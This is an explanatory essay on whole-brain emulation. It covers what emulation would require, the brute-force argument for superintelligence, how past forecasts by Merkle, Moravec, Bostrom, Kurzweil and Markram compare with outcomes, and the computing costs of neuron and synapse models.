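# Whole-brain emulation: its feasibility, its cost, and what it implies for forecasts of superintelligence

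## What is whole-brain emulation, and why do forecasters of superintelligence cite it?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposal to copy a brain into a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, work out how its parts behave, and write a program that behaves as the original brain would have. Popular writers call this "uploading". Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which followed a workshop in Oxford the year before, gave the idea its usual definitions and a roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a detailed survey of the field, rated existing computer models of animal brains on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on all of them, not even the models of a worm's brain.

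Forecasters of machine intelligence took up the idea because it seems to turn an open-ended research question into a matter of counting. Sandberg and Bostrom complained that artificial intelligence had no clear measure of how far it was from success. A brain, by contrast, already exists and has a countable number of cells. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs and used Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to work out when computers would match it. For the software, he suggested that engineers could imitate the brain itself. According to this brute-force argument, engineers can reach human-level machine intelligence by copying neural tissue in enough detail, without a theory of intelligence, and superintelligence follows.

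### What there is to copy

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells and sends out its own. Most neurons in a mouse or a human signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses. A signal passes from one neuron to the next at a synapse, a junction where the sending cell usually releases a chemical that the receiving cell detects. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with use. A brain learns through these changes and changes in the cells themselves, which are together called plasticity. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them at one moment, but it doesn't show the signals passing through them.

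The animals that matter most to the field differ enormously in size. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 in the whole body | about 5,000 chemical synapses, plus 600 direct electrical junctions | about 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Adult fruit fly | 130,000–140,000 in the brain | over 50 million | about 0.04 mm³ |
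| Mouse | 63–70 million | 523 million in one mapped cubic millimetre of cortex | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 1,000–1,400 cm³ |

A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. The human synapse count is uncertain by a factor of ten, and that uncertainty carries over to any estimate that uses the count as a multiplier. Small brains also differ from large ones in more than size, since many of the worm's neurons don't seem to spike and instead vary their voltage smoothly.

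### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run another's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. They use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that reproduces the internal causal dynamics behind those results, at some chosen level of detail.

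They also give a stricter version. Suppose a brain has a state *x*(*t*) at time *t*, receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

Here *f* is the rule that takes the brain from one state to the next, and *g* is the rule that turns states into behaviour. A model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, starting from a close enough state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes a model in which *F* is wrong but *G* compensates for the errors.

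Taken literally, this test is too strict for brains. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until the model and the original diverge, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The behavior of a model that passes would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original could have behaved. An emulation of a person should therefore do something the person might well have done, but it shouldn't be expected to predict what the person will actually do.

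Zanichelli and colleagues draw the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, however, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory trace or report that there was none. The language model falls short because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

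Present-day language models generally fall on the simulation side of this line, or outside the comparison. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the survey's authors, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without copying the feathers and muscles of birds. Progress in language models is therefore weak evidence of how close emulation is.

A model with as many neurons as a human brain still isn't an emulation if it has little of the brain's actual structure. In 2024, according to Asimov Press, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of biological time and ran at 1/120th of real speed. Because the researchers had no human connectome to work from, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each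 neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the realistic number.

Zanichelli and colleagues place brain models on several scales, including how accurate the wiring is, what share of the neurons they include, how many cell types they represent and how much plasticity they have. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons, and they define a "minimal brain emulation" as a model with enough of the right components to be a candidate for emulation. They treat how closely the candidate matches the animal as a separate measurement.

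Sandberg and Bostrom rank levels of success in brain emulation. The lowest are a parts list and a complete scan. Next come a model that shows brain-like activity such as sleep and waking, one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and one that is recognisably a particular individual. They place "social role-fit" above these, meaning that the emulation can fill a role such as a normal human job. This level matters most for forecasts about machines that do human work, but Sandberg and Bostrom list it for completeness and mostly set it aside, because it is hard to define and its relation to the lower levels isn't obvious.

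### The three jobs

An emulation project has to map the brain's structure, find the rules its parts follow, and run the resulting model with a body or an environment.

To map a brain, technicians chemically preserve the tissue after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading, to produce the finished map, called a connectome.

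A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but it shows much less about how a neuron responds to a signal, because that depends on molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss. To learn how neurons respond, researchers record from living ones with electrodes, or with dyes and proteins that glow when a cell is active. They can also use light to switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the others respond. They use these measurements to set the numbers in the model, and can hold some back to test it. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers who want both the activity and the wiring of the same animal must record the activity first.

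The finished model also needs inputs and something to control. A brain receives light, sound and hormones, and it moves muscles, which changes what it receives next. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of *C. elegans* that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, includes this feedback. It connects detailed models of 136 of the worm's 300 neurons to a virtual body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The body moves in the worm's zigzag manner, though the model has far too few neurons to meet the 90% rule. How much body a human emulation would need is unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain and some parts of the body would be enough.

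### The brute-force argument, premise by premise

Different writers state the argument differently and often leave steps out. Written in full, it has five premises:

1. The brain's abilities depend on physical processes that a computer can compute.
2. Researchers can model the brain's parts, and how they interact, without understanding how the whole produces intelligence.
3. Researchers can scan a brain in enough detail to build that model.
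4. Computing becomes cheap enough to run it.
5. Whoever has one copied mind can make more copies of it, or run it faster.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we do, there will be human-level artificial intelligence. He concludes that there will be such intelligence before long unless "defeaters" prevent it, by which he means disasters, a lack of interest, or active prevention.

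The case that human-level machine intelligence is possible at all rests mostly on premise 1, which is also the target of most philosophical objections. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans exceed any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought, and Penrose attributed the difference to quantum processes that follow no algorithm. Chalmers thinks these objections fail. He adds that even if they succeeded, an artificial system need not be a conventional computer, so engineers could build one that exploits whatever processes the brain uses. This seems right as a defence of machine intelligence in general, but it helps the brute-force argument less, because falling prices for ordinary chips would not make a machine built around exotic quantum processes cheaper.

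John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and still have no understanding or no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That measure is enough for forecasting, because a machine that does everything a scientist does will change the world whether or not it has a mind.

Premise 2 makes the argument one of brute force. Without it, emulation would have to wait for a theory of intelligence and would no longer be a shortcut. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a very large database of low-level facts about the brain, plus local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Intelligence would then emerge from the running model, whether or not its builders understood why. However, they add that builders need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test the result.

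Whole-brain emulation also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level below which the details don't matter to the larger behaviour. Computers have such a level, so a programmer can emulate an old machine bit by bit without simulating the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if brains are like turbulence, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. Researchers still disagree about which level would be enough and how much computing it would take.

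Even if whole-brain emulation is possible, that does not establish when it will be achieved. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a process can be computable in principle but infeasible in practice. To predict emulation by 2040, for example, a forecaster needs premises 3 and 4, plus the rates at which scanning improves and computing gets cheaper. The slowest part of the project determines the date, so a trend in computing prices alone gives at best the earliest possible date. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. He reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil's much earlier date relied on estimates of when we could emulate a whole brain, which Chalmers believed most neuroscientists found overoptimistic.

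The phrase "cheap enough" also has two meanings that are easily confused. A government laboratory might be able to afford to run one emulation as an experiment long before anyone could run one for less than a person's salary. That experiment would settle whether human-level machine intelligence is possible, but employers would have no reason to replace people with emulations until running one cost less than paying a person.

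### Faster, more numerous, better

Premise 5 is meant to take the argument from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, including creative work in science, general wisdom and social skills. Chalmers defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

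A machine could outdo a person by thinking faster, running as many copies, or thinking better. *Field Research Paper*, a literature review on a university blog, lists Bostrom's later names for these as speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Suppose someone emulates a good engineer. An emulation running at a hundred times real time gets through a year of thought in under four days. A hundred copies at normal speed can work on a hundred problems at once, though they have to divide up the work and agree on the results. Neither speeding up the emulation nor copying it would let it grasp an idea that the engineer could never have grasped. Both also cost money, because every running copy needs its own computing power, even though copying the file costs almost nothing.

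Whether speed and numbers amount to superintelligence depends partly on the definition. Bostrom's excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they aren't intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. A large group of emulated engineers is much like a company. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so in his view speeding up an engineer doesn't make the engineer more intelligent. A large and fast enough workforce of emulations could transform an economy without meeting either definition.

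Building something that thinks better than a human takes a step beyond emulation. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers argued that runaway growth in intelligence requires an "extendible" method, meaning one that can keep producing greater intelligence, and that brain emulation isn't one. A perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. The usual reply is that many fast emulations would do research and discover how to build something smarter. They might, but none of the five premises establishes how much more research would get done with more and faster researchers.

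## Who claimed that brute force would be enough, and how did their dates turn out?

Forecasters have predicted dates for different parts of the brute-force argument, and readers often take a date for one part as a date for the whole. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox, predicted when a brain could be scanned. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted when the hardware would be powerful enough. Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil also guessed when neuroscientists would know enough to write the software, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a finished model.

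### A brain scan for a billion dollars

Sandberg and Bostrom credit Merkle's *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) as the first attempt at a careful analysis of brain emulation. Merkle wanted to know whether a large research project could map every connection in a human brain, and he estimated the cost of each step.

Merkle divided the brain's 1,350 cubic centimetres into cubes ten nanometres across, small enough to show the thinnest nerve fibres, which gave 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes. Technicians would cut the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Over three years, a thousand electron microscopes would photograph the slices from some 300 angles, so that a computer could reconstruct the inside of each slice as a hospital scanner does. The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars. Merkle allowed 10,000 computer operations for each cube, which would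 cost $340 billion at the prices of the time, the only item that exceeded his budget. But computing had been getting a hundred times cheaper every decade, so he expected this cost to fall to $3.4 billion in ten years and $34 million in twenty. The cost of the whole project would then fall below a billion dollars sometime between about 1999 and 2009.

The plan lacked only software to trace neurons through the images without human help. It didn't require anyone to understand intelligence, or even much about neurons. Merkle suggested a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre on a side as the first target, to be reached in perhaps a decade. He was sure the software was possible because people could already trace neurons by eye, but he admitted that he couldn't infer from this whether success was a few years or a few centuries away.

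No one has scanned a human brain this way. The largest pieces of mammalian brain that researchers have mapped at this level of detail are about a cubic millimetre, a thousand times the volume of Merkle's first target but less than a millionth of a human brain. People still have to correct the software's tracing. Merkle also predicted only when we would have a connectome with estimates of each synapse's type and strength, not a running emulation. He mostly set aside the cells' electrical behaviour, remarking that a proper treatment would double the length of his paper.

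### Scaling up from the retina

In the early 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. His student Moravec disagreed, because the laboratory's mainframe couldn't do even simple stereo vision in real time. Moravec spent the next three decades trying to work out how much computing power human-level intelligence needed.

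His best-known answer starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. As Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it, the retina sends about a million signals down the optic nerve, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

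- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second for the retina
- 10⁹ × 100,000, because the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume = 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the brain

The second line is much shakier than the first. Moravec estimates that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000, giving 10¹². He preferred volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per unit of volume (or per neuron) as the retina.

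Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would fit the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence.

The figure is also a functional estimate, meaning an estimate of the computing needed to do what the brain does by any method, rather than to copy a brain. It works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind very efficient programs that imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together. Someone would have to learn what those groups do before writing such programs.

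Moravec changed his dates a good deal and was unusually open about it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reviewed his earlier forecasts.

| When he made it | How he got the figure | Operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | As before | As before | A supercomputer in about 20 years, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories |
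| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Over those years the requirement grew a hundredfold and the predicted date moved more than four decades later, although the early dates assumed crash programmes that never happened. The 1998 article gave a slightly earlier date than the last row, predicting the cheap machines in the 2020s.

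That hardware forecast was very close for an extrapolation over a quarter of a century. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999, which is close to $1,000 in 1998 money. Nvidia rates it at about 10¹⁴ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The price doesn't include the rest of the computer, and an "instruction" in Moravec's sense isn't quite the same as an arithmetic operation.

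### Hardware plus a few learning rules

In 1998 Bostrom took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as his lower figure. He got the upper one by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and about 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10¹⁷. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Artificial intelligence researchers might have to wait up to ten more years for access to such machines.

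Both predicted dates proved correct. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018.

Bostrom argued that to create the software, engineers would need to know only the brain's learning rules and the rough layout of a newborn's brain. A network with those could learn the rest from rich enough sensory input. His evidence was the flexibility of the cortex, the outer sheet of the brain. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing areas of newborn ferrets, those areas became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He reasoned that if one patch of cortex can take over another's job, the genes probably don't specify a separate intricate circuit for each ability, and there may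 be as few as two or three learning rules to find. He thought neuroscientists might know enough by about 2012, and called this "a wild guess".

By 2012, researchers had no agreed short list of rules that anyone could put into a computer to get a mind that learns as a child does. Bostrom's argument makes it plausible that the list is short, but a short list can still take a long time to find. He based his fifteen-year estimate mainly on how fast the field had grown in the previous fifteen years. In later postscripts, he reported no major breakthrough in general artificial intelligence up to 2008.

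Kurzweil's estimates of the computing needed to match the brain's functions fall between Bostrom's two figures. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's table, in 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he used 10¹⁶ for reproducing the brain's functions and 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person, which is far above Bostrom's upper figure. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. He also expected scanning to give researchers effective models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

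In 2020, $1,000 bought a few hundred times less computing power than Kurzweil had predicted, since a $700 graphics card did about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second at 32 bits. The models of the brain's regions are also behind schedule. The deadline for the conversation test is still ahead, but a language model that passed it would tell us little about Kurzweil's route, because such models draw very little on brain scanning.

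### The ten-year brain

At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, Markram said that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. His claim was more testable than most because he was already running a project meant to lead there, the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, with a computer from IBM. Bostrom recorded that year that its first aim was to build an accurate replica of one cortical column, a small cylinder of cortex with about 10,000 neurons, within two or three years. The researchers modeled each neuron's branching shape and its ion channels, the gates through which currents flow. Simulating the column required about 2 × 10¹³ operations per second.

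Bostrom thought that if the project succeeded, it would give hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing that human intelligence needs. He put that bound at about 2 × 10¹⁹. Scaling up to 86 billion neurons gives a figure ten times higher, but the bigger problem is deciding what would count as success. A cylinder of cortex can't hold a conversation or find food, so a model of one could look right in every electrical recording and still leave out something that intelligence depends on.

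Other groups used similar hardware for very different models. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2006 model by Markram with 10,000 detailed neurons on a Blue Gene/L with 4,096 nodes. A year later an IBM group ran 8 million very simple neurons on 4,096 processors of the same type of machine, ten times slower than real time. These were point neurons, which represent a whole cell as one electrical unit with no branches.

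In November 2009 the IBM group, led by Dharmendra Modha, announced a "cat-scale" simulation. It had 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the numbers in a cat's cortex, and ran hundreds of times slower than real time on one of the largest supercomputers of the day. In an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, which soon reached the press, Markram called the announcement a hoax. He objected that the neurons were modeled as points, without the branches and channels of real cells, and that the model was not close to even an ant's brain.

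The two sides were partly arguing about different things. IBM's claim about size was true, and the run was a feat of engineering. But most people who read "cat-scale" in a headline would have pictured something that worked like a cat's brain, and nothing in the simulation justified that. Nobody had mapped the wiring of a cat's cortex, so the group had to connect its simulated neurons by general rules. This last objection also applied to Markram's own model, because his team had no wiring map either and inferred most of the connections from the shapes of sampled cells.

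In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticising the project's narrow scientific focus and its management. A reorganisation the next year removed Markram from the leadership and moved the project away from simulating a whole human brain. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million. It left detailed brain atlases, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and two large computers with brain-inspired chips.

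Blue Brain carried on separately until the end of 2024. Its main result toward the original goal came in 2015, when Markram and a large team published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of young rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The group also released much of its data and software, and other laboratories have built on its work. The model had about a three-millionth as many neurons as a human brain, and neither project had produced a human brain model by 2019 or by the time it closed.

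### Checking the roadmap's 2019

Sandberg and Bostrom gave dates for many possible levels of detail. The most often repeated are for a spiking neural network, which tracks each neuron's pulses and each synapse's strength but little of the chemistry. They estimated that it would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second). Their table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much computing power as 2019 if prices followed the trend in supercomputers, and 2042 if they followed the trend in ordinary computers.

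The 2019 entry doesn't match its $1 million heading. The supercomputer formula in the appendix starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that did about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $100 million, and assumes a tenfold improvement every 3.7 years. For $1 million, it gives only about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2019 and doesn't reach 10¹⁸ until the middle of 2026. It gives 10¹⁸ in 2019 for a machine that costs $100 million. The popular claim that $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain's spiking neurons by 2019 therefore appears to rest on a hundredfold error.

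The corrected forecast was still too optimistic. In 2019, the fastest supercomputer in the world was Summit, which ran at about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and cost roughly $200 million. Adjusted for inflation, $100 million bought about a tenth of the computing power the formula predicted. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test, at a cost of about $600 million.

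The fair year to check the $1 million version is 2026. The roadmap uses 2007 dollars, so the sum is now about $1.6 million. If a server with eight H100 chips, Nvidia's standard AI processor from 2022, costs $300,000, that sum buys five servers, or forty chips. The size of the shortfall depends on precision, the number of binary digits used for each number, because chips work much faster on short, rough numbers than on long, exact ones.

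| Precision | One H100 at peak (FLOP/s) | Forty H100s (FLOP/s) | Shortfall against 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 370 times |
| 32-bit | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 370 times |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 4.0 × 10¹⁶ | about 25 times |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 7.9 × 10¹⁶ | about 13 times |

Halving the assumed server price would halve the shortfalls. With next-generation eight-chip B200 servers at $500,000 each, the shortfall would shrink to about 5 times at 4-bit precision but grow to about 1,100 times at 64-bit, because Nvidia put the extra speed into low-precision arithmetic.

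The 64-bit row is the like-for-like comparison, because the roadmap's trends come from a test that uses 64-bit numbers. A brain model could probably run at lower precision, but the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, and a simulation of a spiking network spends much of its time looking up scattered synapses. The gap for such a network is therefore probably well above 13 times, though it's hard to say how far above.

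Memory is further behind the forecast than speed. The roadmap estimated that a spiking network would need 8,000 terabytes of storage, and predicted that $1 million would buy this much by 2019 as well. Forty H100s have 3.2 terabytes in total, or 1/2,500 of that. The servers' ordinary memory would add perhaps another ten terabytes.

The target of 10¹⁸ may be too low. The roadmap's row lists 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 operations each and 1,000 time steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second. The Fudan simulation also suggests that a few dozen chips are far too few, since it ran far slower than real time even on 14,000.

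The roadmap's more cautious trend has been far more accurate. Its formula for ordinary computers gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $1 million in 2026, within a fifth of the 64-bit figure in the table. That trend puts the date for a spiking network at 2042, and so far 64-bit hardware prices have not contradicted it.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters came closest on hardware. Moravec and Bostrom were nearly right, but Kurzweil's forecast and the roadmap's faster column were wrong because they projected rapid growth in computing power per dollar. The roadmap's error fairly clearly came from using the trend in supercomputer performance, which rose so fast partly because governments kept buying machines with more processors. Adding processors makes a machine faster, but it doesn't make computing power cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that growth in processor numbers might run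 into limits of energy, cooling and space, but they still used the trend for their optimistic dates.

Merkle's project is another sign that hardware wasn't the obstacle. The image analysis he described needs about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. About 140 H100s running at their 16-bit peak could do that in three years, for some $5 million at the price assumed above. Real programs need far more than his 10,000 operations per cube and rarely reach a chip's peak, but even ten times that cost would have fitted easily within his billion dollars. He underestimated the difficulty of slicing, imaging and tracing the tissue.

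The predicted dates for understanding the brain's mechanisms did worse. Bostrom's 2012, Markram's 2019 and Kurzweil's mid-2020s all passed without researchers gaining the knowledge predicted. Smaller animals provide the best evidence that slow computers didn't cause this failure. By the roadmap's scaling, $1 million should have bought enough computing for a spiking model of a mouse brain by 2023, even on the cautious trend, and computers could already handle a honeybee brain in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate immediately. The strongest example is the worm, whose nervous system researchers had already mapped when Merkle wrote in 1989. A laptop has ample power to simulate its 300 neurons, yet nobody has a worm emulation that scores well on every measure.

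It's harder to judge whether the forecasters were right that faster hardware would lead to more capable machines. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an excerpt from his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power". He had decent evidence. Programs could follow a white line with a million instructions per second and a road with a hundred million, and programs that read print and recognised speech improved as computers got faster. But supercomputers passed his estimate of the human brain's computing power around 2005, and nothing like a human mind appeared. His reply is also reasonable. Artificial intelligence researchers didn't have those supercomputers, because nobody would dedicate a machine costing twenty million dollars to imitating one person when people are already plentiful.

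On this point I'd give Moravec more credit than his critics usually do.

The 1998 article describes large computers that would learn from big collections of examples under human supervision, after which engineers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. Companies build language models in much the same way today. This prediction, his strongest, supports a different argument from the brute-force one, because the models got their abilities from training data and not from a copy of anyone's neurons.

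Many of these dates were conditional or concerned hardware alone, which gives the forecasters a general defence. Bostrom explained in 2008 that he had set out "the case for" superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against, and that he put the chance below 50%. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the earliest years in which a given sum would buy enough computing if Moore's law continued, and called their roadmap a first draft. Merkle listed twenty assumptions, and his forecast depended on a billion-dollar project that no government started. If the forecasts are read with these qualifications, the absence of emulated brains in 2026 does not refute any of them.

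The defence works, but a forecast only of when the hardware will be affordable can't also show that human-level intelligence will follow, and that second claim is why people paid attention to the dates. The defence also doesn't fit Markram very well, because his ten-year forecast depended on money and computers, and he got a large share of both.

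## How much computing would a running human brain need?

Using hardware prices to predict when emulation will arrive requires knowing how much computing it would use. Estimates range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, mainly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's physical detail a model has to include. Sandberg and Bostrom listed the possible levels of detail and estimated the computing a human brain would require at each, without trying to settle which level is necessary.

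| Level | What the model tracks | Quantities stored | Storage (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogue network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neural network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's state | 10¹⁵ | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents along each neuron's branches | 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
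| Proteome | The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10¹⁹ | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | The above, plus how proteins have joined together | 10²⁰ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | The above, plus where in the cell they are | 10²¹ | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |

The least detailed model in the table groups neurons by the thousand and needs about 100 operations a second for each of its 10¹³ connections. The most detailed model tracks 10²¹ quantities, such as how many proteins of one kind are in a particular state in one part of a cell, and needs a billion operations a second for each. Chemical reactions are much faster than changes in a group's average activity, so the program has to advance in smaller time steps, and each step takes more arithmetic. With a hundred million times as many quantities and ten million times as much work on each, the most detailed model needs 10¹⁵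 times as much computing as the least detailed one.

In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, experts mostly favoured levels of detail from the spiking network to the metabolome, whose computing requirements differ by a factor of ten million. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two others thought early emulations might need some of the protein detail. These were guesses, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question unresolved. Functional estimates, such as Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 figure of around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, don't help here because they are for matching what the brain can do, not for running a copy of it.

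### What one neuron costs

Most large models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with one voltage *V*:

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*rest) + *RI*

An incoming current *I* pushes the voltage up, and the leak pulls it back towards its resting value *V*rest at a speed set by τ. *R* is the cell's electrical resistance. When *V* reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. Eugene Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the operations that a range of such models need to simulate each millisecond of brain time. He counted about 5 for this model and 13 for his own, which adds a second variable so that the cell can fire in bursts or fire more slowly under steady input.

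A real neuron has no fixed threshold. It spikes because channels in its membrane open and let charged atoms through, and the resulting change in voltage opens more channels. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out equations for this in 1952 from the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*Na *m*³*h*(*V* − *E*Na) − *g*K *n*⁴(*V* − *E*K) − *g*L(*V* − *E*L)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to hold charge. The three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each *g* is the maximum conductance for its current, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current stops flowing. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own equation, with rates calculated from exponentials of the voltage. A simulation needs steps of about a tenth of a millisecond to follow a spike. Izhikevich counted 120 operations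 per step, or 1,200 per simulated millisecond.

Point-neuron models leave out dendrites, the long branches where most of a neuron's synapses sit. A signal that arrives at the tip of a dendrite reaches the cell body later and weaker than one that arrives close by, and some dendrites also produce local spikes of their own. A compartment model divides the cell into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and computes the currents between neighbouring segments. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of segments, which ranges from a handful to thousands.

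### Why the synapses dominate

In the synapse model that needs the least computation, each connection has a fixed strength, or weight. When a spike arrives, the program adds the weight to the receiving neuron's input. Otherwise it does nothing.

Real synapses also change from one moment to the next. A synapse that has just released its chemical has less left for the next spike, though a rapid series of spikes can also make it release a larger share. The Tsodyks–Markram model, which Markram helped to devise in the 1990s, describes this with two variables. One, *x*, is the fraction of the chemical supply that is ready for use, and the other, *u*, is the share of this that a spike releases. Between spikes both drift back to their resting values:

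d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)/τrec,  d*u*/d*t* = (*U* − *u*)/τfac

When a spike arrives, *u* jumps and *x* drops by the amount released, *ux*. A third variable holds the receiving cell's current, which fades after each spike. Updating all three takes about 8 operations.

| Model | Operations per millisecond |
|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 5 |
| Izhikevich neuron | 13 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, one compartment | 1,200 |
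| Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, five compartments | 3,450 |
| Fixed synapse, one spike a second | about 0.002 |
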